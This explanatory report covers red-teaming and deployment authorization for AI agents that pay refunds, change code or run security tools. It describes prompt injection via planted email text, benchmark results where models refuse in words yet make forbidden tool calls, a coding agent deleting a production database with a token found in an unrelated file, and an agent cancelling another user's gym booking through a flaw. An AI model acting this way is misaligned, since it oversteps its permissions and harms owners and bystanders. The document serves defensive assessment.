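# Red-teaming and authorizing AI agents that can change code, move money or operate security tools

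## How an AI agent acts, and who permits it to

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its output can cause actions in other systems. A language model on its own only produces text, but once developers connect it to a code repository, a payment service or a company's security software, that text can merge a change, pay an invoice or silence an alert. These actions are consequential because their effects on data, money, access or security matter outside the conversation. Only some of them are easy to undo.

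Before an organization runs such an agent on live systems, it has good reason to have someone attack the agent, which is called red-teaming. It also needs someone to decide, partly from the results, whether the agent may run, which is called deployment authorization.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defense. Anyone who approves an agent that moves money is probably going beyond that advice, and should be able to explain why the risk is acceptable, starting with how the agent acts.

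### One request, from instruction to refund

At a hypothetical online shop, a support worker tells the agent that handles complaints to settle the ticket about a cracked kettle. The agent's software sends the model this instruction, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, and the model determines when and how to call them.

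The first tool calls look up the order record and the ticket, which contains the customer's email. The surrounding software runs each lookup and adds the result to the text the model works from. That text now contains both a record written by the shop's own systems and an email written by a stranger.

Next the model outputs a call to the refund tool:

```
{
  "id": "call_0417",
  "name": "issue_refund",
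  "input": {
    "order_id": "A-20931",
    "amount": 48.00,
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason": "item arrived damaged"
  }
}
```

The call follows the layout in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. It contains an identifier for matching the result to the call later, the name of the tool, and an input object with the arguments. No money has moved at this point, because the call is text in a fixed format and, in Anthropic's words, "the model never runs anything on its own."

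Ordinary software then reads the call, attaches a stored credential and sends the request to the payment service. The credential is a secret key or token that the service accepts as proof that the request comes from the shop. The model doesn't need to see it. Because the key is valid and the request is well-formed, the service pays out $48. Its records would look the same if a manager had ordered the refund, if the model had picked the wrong order, or if a fraudster had arranged the refund.

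The software then returns the result to the model, which outputs either another tool call or a closing message to the support worker. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, the developer sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the tool call and its output together. So unless the software trims the history, a sentence that someone planted in the customer's email is still in the model's input when it writes its tenth call.

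Where a tool runs also affects whether the developer can block a call to it. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's machines. The refund tool is a client tool, so the shop's code can block a refund the model requests before any money moves. An enforcement point is software outside the model that can block a tool call, whatever the model outputs. A server tool's results arrive in the same response as the call, so the developer's code has no chance to block the call before it runs.

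The model is therefore one of several parts of the agent. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) complain in their survey of agent security research, *LLM agents security duality*, that most work still concentrates on the model and neglects the rest. In the shop, the model chose which order to refund and how much, but a developer decided to offer a refund tool, somebody issued the payment key, and a programmer wrote the code that used it.

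### Whose instructions, and whose authority

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, the kettle customer's email could contain a hidden instruction to refund a different, more expensive order. If the agent refunds it, the customer has carried out a prompt injection without logging in to the shop's systems.

The weakness is fundamental to how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) contrasts it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers prevent SQL injection by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so the database engine cannot interpret it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one,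 from all the text so far, which includes both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email. Xu and colleagues call the failure "instruction boundary collapse."

Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to some instructions or by marking untrusted passages. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that either method will stop attacks completely. He advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

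Under the rule, an agent that has just read a customer's email could not grant a refund, because customers cannot grant themselves refunds. This is safe, but it rules out the product the shop wanted. The shop can have a person approve each refund, limit what the tool can do, or accept some residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are in place).

The underlying problem is older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler a license to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination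 for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler held the license and let it overwrite the bills.

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The refund agent becomes one when it uses the shop's payment key to send money to a stranger who could not have made the payment himself. Hardy explained that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources," the user's and its own, and had no way to specify which authority to use for each file.

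In Hardy's account, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when the staff added the license. Similarly, a new tool or a broader credential can make an agent unsafe after it has passed testing, even if nobody has changed the model. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a thing and authorizes access to it. For the shop, this would mean a refund tool that works only on the order attached to the open ticket. A planted instruction might still sway the model, but the tool call would have no field for naming another order. David C argues that models are "inherently confusable," unlike Hardy's compiler, which its owners could repair. That argument is compatible with Hardy's remedy, because a narrower tool limits the damage without making the model harder to fool.

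Least privilege is the general form of this advice. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the harm from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. An agent that installs security patches, for example, should not be able to delete firewall logs. In a scenario described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, such an agent deletes them because a malicious insider adds the request to a routine patching order and the agent has write access across the file system.

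The main difficulty in setting an agent's permissions is knowing what its job requires. People tend to buy agents for tasks they cannot fully specify in advance, and a developer who cannot list what the agent will need is strongly tempted to grant too much access.

### Red-teaming, and three things it is not

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail in the ways an attacker or an unlucky user might. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces the name to American military simulations of the Cold War, in which a red team played the enemy. Security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

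The meaning of "red-teaming" became looser when the term was applied to AI. At the DEF CON hacker conference, thousands of people attacked eight language models, mainly by typing prompts, and some experts think this was closer to stress-testing software than to a staged break-in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* broadly enough to cover both. Its glossary of security terms describes organized testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help.

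To test the refund agent, a red team might build a copy of the shop with play money, plant an instruction in a customer's email, and check the ledger to see whether the agent followed it. The team should also test cases an attacker would have no reason to set up, such as two customers with the same name. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, this is an unprompted failure, meaning a harmful action during ordinary work with no attacker present.

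People often use "red-teaming" to mean any kind of testing. CSET warns regulators against this because a rule requiring red-teaming could then mean almost anything. Most of the confusion comes from three related terms.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so a buyer can use it to compare two models on equal terms. When an attack almost works, a red team tries a variation, which a benchmark doesn't allow because its tasks are fixed.

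In a penetration test, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors work under specific constraints and try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features. At the shop, they might try to steal the payment key or break into the server. The planted email gets the money sent while the key stays secret and the server stays locked. Penetration testing overlaps with red-teaming, since another definition in the same entry has testers mimic real-world attacks, as red teams do. The federal security control *CA-8 Penetration Testing* treats red-team exercises as more comprehensive than penetration tests and closer to real conditions.

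An audit compares what an organization does with what its rules require. An auditor can check whether someone approved the agent, whether its credentials match the list and whether there are logs, all without attacking anything. But good records can mislead the auditor. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every action ran under the agent's trusted identity.

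### Two decisions with one name

"Authorization" has two different meanings, and conflating them causes much confusion about agents. NIST's *authorization* entry lists both. The first is a senior manager's official decision to let a system operate and explicitly accept the risk. The second is the process of checking that a particular request is approved for the person or program making it. "The agent is authorized to issue refunds" might mean that a director signed a document, or only that the payment key works.

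Deployment authorization is the decision by an accountable person, the approving official, that a system may operate with stated tools, limits and conditions. The equivalent role in US government practice is NIST's *authorizing official*, who has the authority to formally assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The approving official decides before the system starts work and has options besides approving or refusing. The authorization does not last indefinitely. The federal control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6* requires organizations to update their authorizations at an interval they set themselves.

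Call permission is the decision, made when an agent requests a tool call, about whether that call may run. Software makes this decision, perhaps thousands of times a day, and can use only the information its programmers supplied, such as the order number, the amount and the receiving card. The approving official, by contrast, can ask whether the shop could bear the losses and whether anyone would notice them in time.

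Either decision can be sound while the other fails. Suppose the official at the shop sensibly allows refunds of up to $50, once per order, and only to the card that paid. The programmers, however, have the software check the agent's permissions only once, at startup, and remember the answer. A planted email then leads the model to request a $48 refund to a card that never paid for anything. The call permission fails because the software relies on its remembered "allow" and pays.

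The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case. An attacker compromises a scheduling component, a support agent relies on stored permissions, and the attacker then reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against relying on stored permissions in this way in 1975. Their principle of complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, and they wanted designers to be skeptical of any proposal to save time by remembering the results of earlier checks.

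Now suppose the software correctly tests every call against all three limits, but the official authorized the deployment based on red-team results from a month when the agent could only look up orders. Nobody has asked what happens when many customers lie at once. One night a fraud ring reports damage on two hundred genuine orders at $48 each. Every refund is under $50, is the only one for its order, and goes to the card that paid, so the software permits all two hundred and the shop loses $9,600. The call permission worked as designed, so the fault was in the deployment authorization. More careful checking against the same limits would not have prevented the loss. The official has to change the terms, for instance by adding a daily ceiling.

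## Why safety evidence about a chatbot is not enough for an agent

The official at the shop approved refunds based on tests from a month when the agent could only look up orders. An official could easily have even less evidence, such as only the model developer's figures on how often the model refuses harmful requests in chat. Most published safety tests produce such figures. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, the overwhelming majority of which examined text. The survey identified none that scored refusals and tool calls together.

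The argument against relying on such figures has four premises:

1. A chatbot usually does harm through a person who reads its text, while an agent can do harm directly.
2. The thing that needs assurance is the model together with its tools, credentials and data sources.
3. A model that refuses in words may still act.
4. Errors add up over a long task and change the conditions for later steps.

### Who stands between the output and the harm

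If a user asks a chatbot for an email that would persuade someone to reveal a social security number, and the chatbot writes it, the user still has to send it to a victim. An agent with a browser can both write the email and send it. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) built a test from pairs of requests like this in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*.

The person reading a chatbot's answer is a modest safeguard. That reader may be the wrongdoer, and honest readers often believe what they read. But a reader takes time, may check the answer against another source, and may decide to do nothing. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a cracked kettle earns a double refund, no money moves until a clerk pays it. An agent that makes the same mistake can immediately send the refund request to the payment service.

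The first premise is only that an agent can cause harm without a person first reading and acting on its output. If a shop has a clerk approve every refund, a person reviews the agent's decision before it takes effect, and in that respect the agent is like a chatbot.

### What the evidence has to be about

A tested agent can become unsafe when it gets a new tool, a broader credential or a new data source that strangers can write to. Hardy's compiler became unsafe when it was given an added license. Evidence about the model alone would not reflect any of these changes.

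Much smaller changes, such as an extra paragraph in the developer's standing instructions, can also affect whether a model misuses its tools. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools in settings such as finance and pharmaceuticals, then sent requests that the models should not have acted on. They ran every request under three versions of the instructions: a neutral one, one with an added paragraph telling the model to verify that an action was authorized, and one with an added paragraph urging it to call tools proactively. GPT-5.2 made no forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the cautious paragraph, 31% with the neutral instructions and 16% with the paragraph that urged tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 varied less, at 95%, 80% and 74%.

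Unexpectedly, DeepSeek V3.2 avoided forbidden calls more often when the instructions urged it to use tools (50% of runs) than when they were neutral (21%), mainly because it called fewer tools overall. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. A developer who adds a sentence to make the shop's agent more helpful therefore can't assume that the effect on safety will be small, or predict its direction.

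### Do refusals in words carry over to actions?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and since 2024 several teams have compared how well this training works in chat and in tool use.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 openly malicious tasks, covering crimes such as fraud and harassment, which were expanded into 440 variants. Each task required two to eight tools, all harmless imitations. Most scoring used fixed checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. On the public test set, with no attempt to disguise the request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% of tasks, GPT-4o 48.9% and Mistral Large 2 1.1%.

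The team also rewrote some tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat versions and 50.0% of the agent versions. For three Claude models, the gap was only about seven percentage points. The paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, but every percentage in the comparison fits a sample of 44, in which case seven points would be three tasks.

The gap changed when the researchers added a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get past a model's refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then refused 72.7% of requests in chat but only 29.5% as an agent, while Claude 3 Haiku refused 72.7% in chat and 90.9% as an agent. So a chat score can overstate or understate how safe a model is as an agent, although it overstated safety in most of these comparisons.

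Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap with browser agents. They assembled 100 harmful browser tasks, most of them on imitation websites, and paired each with a chat version. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful behaviors in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted 11% and 10%, so the weakness varied widely between models. A later review, *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), describes a web agent that failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the underlying model refused all of them on its own.

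When Kumar and colleagues gave the chat models dummy tools but no browser, the models refused about as often as in plain chat, so having tools available was not enough to cause the drop in refusals. Putting a long web page in front of the request also made little difference, except for Gemini 1.5. The team suspects that developers had done too little safety training on agent tasks, where page contents and earlier actions fill the model's input, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

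By February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira had tested newer models, scoring words and actions in the same run. Software compared each tool call with a list of forbidden actions, and a text-matching program looked for a refusal in the model's final message. Even with the cautious instructions, the model refused in words but attempted a forbidden call in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. GPT-5.2 had the worst result. Under the instructions that urged tool use, it attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs in which it refused in words, or 79.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate under the same instructions was 7.2%.

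In one run, Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and concluded that it should not help bypass security. It then called a credentials tool for four production secrets, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. Enforcement software blocked the calls, but they would have succeeded in the runs without it.

The study's design does not fully support the paper's claim that text safety "does not transfer". The final message comes after the tool calls, so a model that reads a patient's file and then declines to reveal it gets the same score as one that exports the file and claims to have refused. A hospital might tolerate the first behavior. The distinction doesn't matter for a refund tool, because a refusal after the payment comes too late. The researchers also did not run the requests as plain chat, so their results cannot show how well a chat score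 would have predicted the tool calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, made that comparison in October 2026. They tested five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each harmful request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Their main measure counts only requests that the model had refused in chat:

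$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools and no added pressure, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, which gives a Δ (the share of refused requests that led to an unsafe call) of 0.52. Llama-3.1-70B, which refused most often in chat, had a Δ of 0.23. Command R 7B had the lowest Δ, 0.10, but it looked safer because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Much of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good record was also due to inaction, since it made no tool call in 74% of its runs with neutral instructions.

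Some of the gap in this experiment could come from wording, because the tool versions name particular tools and the chat versions do not. Cartagena and Teixeira tested the effect of naming tools and found a significant difference for only one of their six models, so wording probably does not account for the whole gap.

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause inside the models and identified a direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful chat requests from benign ones. Activity along this direction fell in four of the five models when tools were present, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the activity to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call. These models seem to use some, but not all, of the same internal mechanisms to refuse in words and to refuse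 to act.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) provides the best evidence that refusals partly carry over from text to actions. The study gave seven small open-weight models one tool, which fetched a web page. The models called it on between 7.8% and 89.9% of harmful requests, and about a third of those calls came with a written refusal. The researchers then trained models to refuse the same behaviors in plain text. Harmful calls became less frequent but did not stop in three combinations of model and training method that left ordinary tool use intact. The researchers tried each training method only once, so the result is tentative, but it counts against the strong claim that safety training on text has no effect on actions.

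Testing actions alone can also mislead. In the same data, Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, so a tester who counted only tool calls would have ranked it the safest. However, it often answered harmfully from memory instead, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful overall.

The third premise holds, but in a weaker form than the slogan suggests. Refusals in chat carry over to agents to some extent, but how much depends on the model, the instructions and the tools, and an official cannot work it out from a chat score. The measured rates will also become outdated. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tests in February 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

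All of these experiments also start with a harmful request from the user. The shop's support worker asks for a refund for a cracked kettle, which the model has no reason to refuse. If the refund goes wrong because of a planted instruction or because two customers have the same name, the model's record of refusing malicious users would do little to help predict that failure.

### How errors add up

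If each step of a task goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ steps go right is $0.99^n$, or about 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50.

In practice, an agent's steps depend on one another. If the refund agent opens the wrong order at its second step, it may refund that order at the fifth, email the wrong customer at the sixth and close the ticket at the seventh. Each later step is reasonable given what the records now show. Closing the ticket also removes the most likely reason for an employee to check the case again. In a chat, a wrong answer can mislead the model in later answers, but it does not change the shop's records.

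Dependence between steps can also help, because an agent can use the result of one step to correct an error in the next. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed most of their imitation tools to allow this, for example by returning a message that a file did not exist. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more likely than GPT-4o to invent arguments for its calls and less able to recover from the resulting errors. A tester who knows only how often single steps fail therefore can't calculate how often whole tasks fail, and has to run whole tasks to find out.

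Repetition also weakens refusals. In chat, a refusal usually ends the matter unless the user tries again, but an agent's software may automatically prompt the model for its next step. Kumar and colleagues show a log in which an agent built on o1-mini was told to register an account under false details. It refused three times, began to fill in a false name, and then went back to refusing. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that late refusals can also limit the damage, because an agent that stops halfway leaves a malicious task unfinished, whereas a chatbot may already have given away the dangerous information. This helps if the damage comes at the end of the task, but not if the agent has already transferred money at an earlier step.

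Some actions are harmless individually but can cause harm together. A single failed login is common, so Kumar and colleagues classed login attempts as harmful only when an agent made more than three. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their scoring, which examines one call at a time, would miss a series of harmless calls that together cause harm.

The fourth premise rests more on reasoning than on measurement. These studies show agents failing in multi-step tasks, but none traces how one mistake in ordinary work leads to the next.

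### What belongs in the assurance file

An assurance file is the evidence an approving official relies on. If the four premises hold even in their weaker forms, the files for a chatbot and an agent should differ in the following ways.

| | Chatbot that only answers | Agent that can act |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit of failure** | A harmful or false answer that a reader could act on | A call, or a sequence of calls, that causes a harmful change or disclosure, whatever the accompanying text; harmful answers count too |
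| **Test environment** | The model with its standing instructions and the documents it answers from | A copy of the deployment with the same tools, permissions and kinds of data, including records the agent can change |
| **Evidence recorded** | Prompts, answers and the judgments made of them | The same, plus every tool call with its arguments and result, and the state of the records before and after |
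| **What triggers a retest** | A new model, new instructions or new source documents | Any of these, or a change to a tool, credential, data source, spending limit or the software that runs the loop |

An agent needs more safety evidence than a chatbot, but some of that evidence is easier to score. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) treats compliance through tools as something a tester can check directly, because the model either calls the relevant function or does not. Text replies need more interpretation, because "I can't do that" may be a refusal on principle or only a report that the model lacks the means.

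Cartagena and Teixeira spent only about $120 on model access for some 17,500 planned runs, which suggests that model access need not make retesting after every change expensive. Mock tools kept their costs down, but these tools returned all their data to any caller, with no login and no real consequences. An organization that wants to know what its own agent would do has to build a test environment closer to its real system, and that is probably where most of the cost lies.

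### Chatbot against agent, or a scale of authority

The table draws a clean line between two kinds of system, and there are good objections to it.

Even a chatbot with no tools can commit its owner to something. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's own bereavement travel policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied, and got no refund.

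In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling does not depend on whether a language model was involved.

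Anyone who tests a customer-service chatbot should therefore look for false promises as well as offensive or dangerous text. Still, as the first premise describes, the harm occurred only because Moffatt read the answer, believed it and bought the tickets. Airline employees could then refuse the claim, and the order to pay came fifteen months after the conversation. An agent with a refund tool could have paid on the day Moffatt applied, before the airline had a chance to contest the payment.

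Many chatbots already use tools, which makes them agents, whatever their makers call them. Andriushchenko and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT offered web search and a code interpreter to millions of people. A buyer who treats such a product as just a chatbot because it has a chat window will ask for the wrong evidence.

Some agents can only read, and demanding a full copy of the deployment to test one that fetches public web pages seems excessive. Nawal and colleagues scored only their models' answers and did not penalize fetching a page. That is sensible for public pages but not for medical records. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that a forbidden query is itself the violation, because it reaches the data source as soon as it runs, even if the model never repeats what it found.

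These cases fit better on a scale of authority, which measures what a system can change or disclose before a person can stop it. A chatbot that answers questions from the shop's public returns policy sits near the bottom. An agent that looks up orders is higher, because it can reveal one customer's address to another. An agent that pays refunds of up to $50 on its own is higher again, and one that can refund any amount to any card is higher still. A system's position depends on the tools, credentials and approvals around the model, so two products built on the same model can sit far apart.

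Most of the requirements in the agent's column can get stricter as the agent gets more authority, including how closely the test copy matches the real system and how small a change triggers a retest. But the call log is needed as soon as a system can make any tool call, because a transcript of the conversation no longer covers everything the system did. If the shop classifies its order-lookup agent as a chatbot because the agent cannot spend money, the shop may have no record of whose orders the agent opened.

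## Which actions count as destructive

An approving official needs to know, for every tool an agent can use, how much damage the worst call could do and whether anyone could repair it. If an agent acts before a person can stop it, a shop can absorb a $48 refund to the wrong card but might not survive having its order database wiped.

A destructive call is a tool call that removes, overwrites or disables something of value, and that nobody can cheaply undo in the setting where it runs. Four questions help to identify and rate one:

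1. What does the call remove, overwrite or disable, and what was it worth?
2. Can anyone restore it, and at what cost in time, money and work?
3. How far does the effect reach: one record, every customer, people outside the organization?
4. Was the person behind the request entitled to ask for it?

Whether a tool call is destructive depends on what is lost and how hard it is to restore. How serious it is depends partly on how widely its effects spread. A call can be destructive even when the person ordering it has the right to do so, as when an owner orders the destruction of her own records. The official still has to ask whether the person has that right, because the loss may fall on someone who never agreed to it.

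### Consequential, irreversible, unauthorized

People often use "destructive" for actions that are merely important, permanent or forbidden. Small examples from the shop show how these come apart.

Destructive calls are a minority of consequential calls. For example, if a customer asks the agent to change a delivery address before the parcel leaves, the change is consequential because the parcel will go somewhere else. It is not destructive, because the customer is entitled to ask for it, the old address stays in the order history, and the agent can change it back.

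An irreversible action can be trivial. If an agent adds a routine entry to an append-only log, nobody can remove the entry, but nothing is lost. An unauthorized action can also be trivial, such as saving a draft reply in a folder the agent was told not to touch.

Suppose the shop's owner tells the agent to wipe the product catalog, regrets it, and has her staff spend a week retyping it from a printed copy. The agent's call was destructive because it took that much work to undo, even though the owner was entitled to order it and her staff could restore the catalog.

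The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise human oversight of "high-impact or irreversible actions," according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Taken literally, "irreversible" includes every shipping notice a shop emails but excludes a deletion whose data is restored three days later. Whoever writes a rule from this advice therefore has to define "high-impact" so that it covers such deletions.

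### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, which those companies depended on. The next day, the founder described what happened in a post on X (Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

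The agent needed a credential to delete the volume, and it found a token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Because the token was valid, Railway's software deleted the volume, which held the production data, without asking for confirmation.

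The backups disappeared as well, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

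On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that the API deleted the volume immediately, but he differs from Crane on two points.

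Crane complains that Railway doesn't let users limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gives access to everything. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones tied to a single project or environment, and that this token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Both men are partly right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but the only thing he mentions that limits what it can do there is a login system for third-party apps. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion, but a token for managing the domains of live services presumably has to work in production, where it could probably still have deleted the volume.

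They also differ on backups. Crane believed everything recent was gone. Abdelwahab writes that Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The recovery suggests he is right that a copy survived. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover anything. A deletion isn't easy to undo if the owner can't see the surviving copy and the vendor can't promise to restore it.

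Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer reported on Railway's support forum that he had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost his production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread mentions neither offsite backups nor a recovery. It also gives no sign that an agent was involved, so the command was dangerous when people used it too.

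The PocketOS deletion was therefore destructive even though it proved reversible. The data came back only after three days, extensive manual work and the personal involvement of Railway's chief executive.

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because the model's input by then included the accusing question and its explanation need not match what led to the deletion.

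One of the rules it quoted prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule as quoted did not cover it. A list of forbidden commands will always have gaps like this, which is a good reason to define destructive calls by their effects.

### The same call after Railway's change

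Until that week, a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions made through the API were immediate. After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours. This is called a soft delete, where the system marks the data as deleted but keeps it until the waiting period ends.

Whether a call is destructive depends on both the call and its setting. The PocketOS request was destructive in April, but if the same model sent it today with the same token and arguments, someone at the company could restore the volume that afternoon. Even in April, the same call would have been harmless on a volume that held nothing of value.

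Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how soon someone notices it. Crane noticed the loss quickly and contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes a volume on the Friday evening before a long weekend and nobody looks until Tuesday, the 48 hours will have run out. Any service that depends on the volume presumably also stops working until someone restores it, so even a recoverable deletion can mean a day of lost business.

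An official should record the date and the assumptions behind each rating, because a vendor can change how dangerous an agent's actions are. Railway made its customers safer by changing a default. Another vendor could just as easily shorten a waiting period, which would make a customer's agent more dangerous even if the customer changed nothing.

### Hard cases

A force push replaces the history of a branch, which is a line of development in the code, with the sender's version. The rule in Crane's post treats every force push as destructive, which is too broad. A force push is routine cleanup on a branch that only the agent uses, but on a shared branch it can remove colleagues' work from the server. Often somebody has a copy on a laptop and can restore the work within minutes, but the official can't count on that and should rate a force push to a shared branch as destructive unless the server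 keeps the old version.

A refund always takes money from the shop but doesn't always leave it worse off. If the kettle did arrive cracked, the shop owed the money, so the refund is consequential but not destructive. If the agent paid a stranger, the shop has lost $48 and would probably spend more than that trying to get it back, so the refund is destructive, though minor. The software may be unable to tell the two calls apart, so the official has to rate the refund tool by the worst calls it permits and by how many can go through before someone intervenes, as the fraud ring's two hundred claims illustrate.

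Sending an email is irreversible but not destructive, because it removes nothing. This is true even if the agent sends the customer list to a competitor. The list's secrecy arguably has value, but counting its loss as destruction would make almost every leak destructive, and a backup, the usual precaution against destruction, can't undo a leak. It is clearer to treat disclosure as a separate harm and give it equal weight in the authorization, because an official who looks only for destructive calls will miss it.

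Deleting a log is destructive unless a copy is stored where the agent cannot write to it. No service stops working, so the loss appears only when someone needs to know what happened. In the scenario in which a patching agent deletes firewall logs, those logs might be the only trace of an intruder. If the firewall also sends each entry to a machine that the agent cannot write to, the deletion is a nuisance. The Australian Signals Directorate advised in July 2026 that organizations should be able to review and reverse an agent's actions, which nobody can do without records.

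Disabling an alert can be destructive even though an employee can switch it back on in seconds, because events may go unnoticed while it is off. If the system stored those events and can check them afterwards, little is lost. Otherwise, the loss grows for as long as the alert stays off, and an action that was recoverable at first may become destructive within hours. Dismissing a single alert is usually less serious, because a record of the event remains.

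The main problem in the gym-booking incident of August 2026 was that an agent did things its user had no right to do. Andrew, an Australian who works in the AI industry, asked an agent running on OpenClaw to book him a gym class. The agent found a security flaw and booked classes months beyond the gym's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). When Andrew asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation. It removed the person at the top of the list, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

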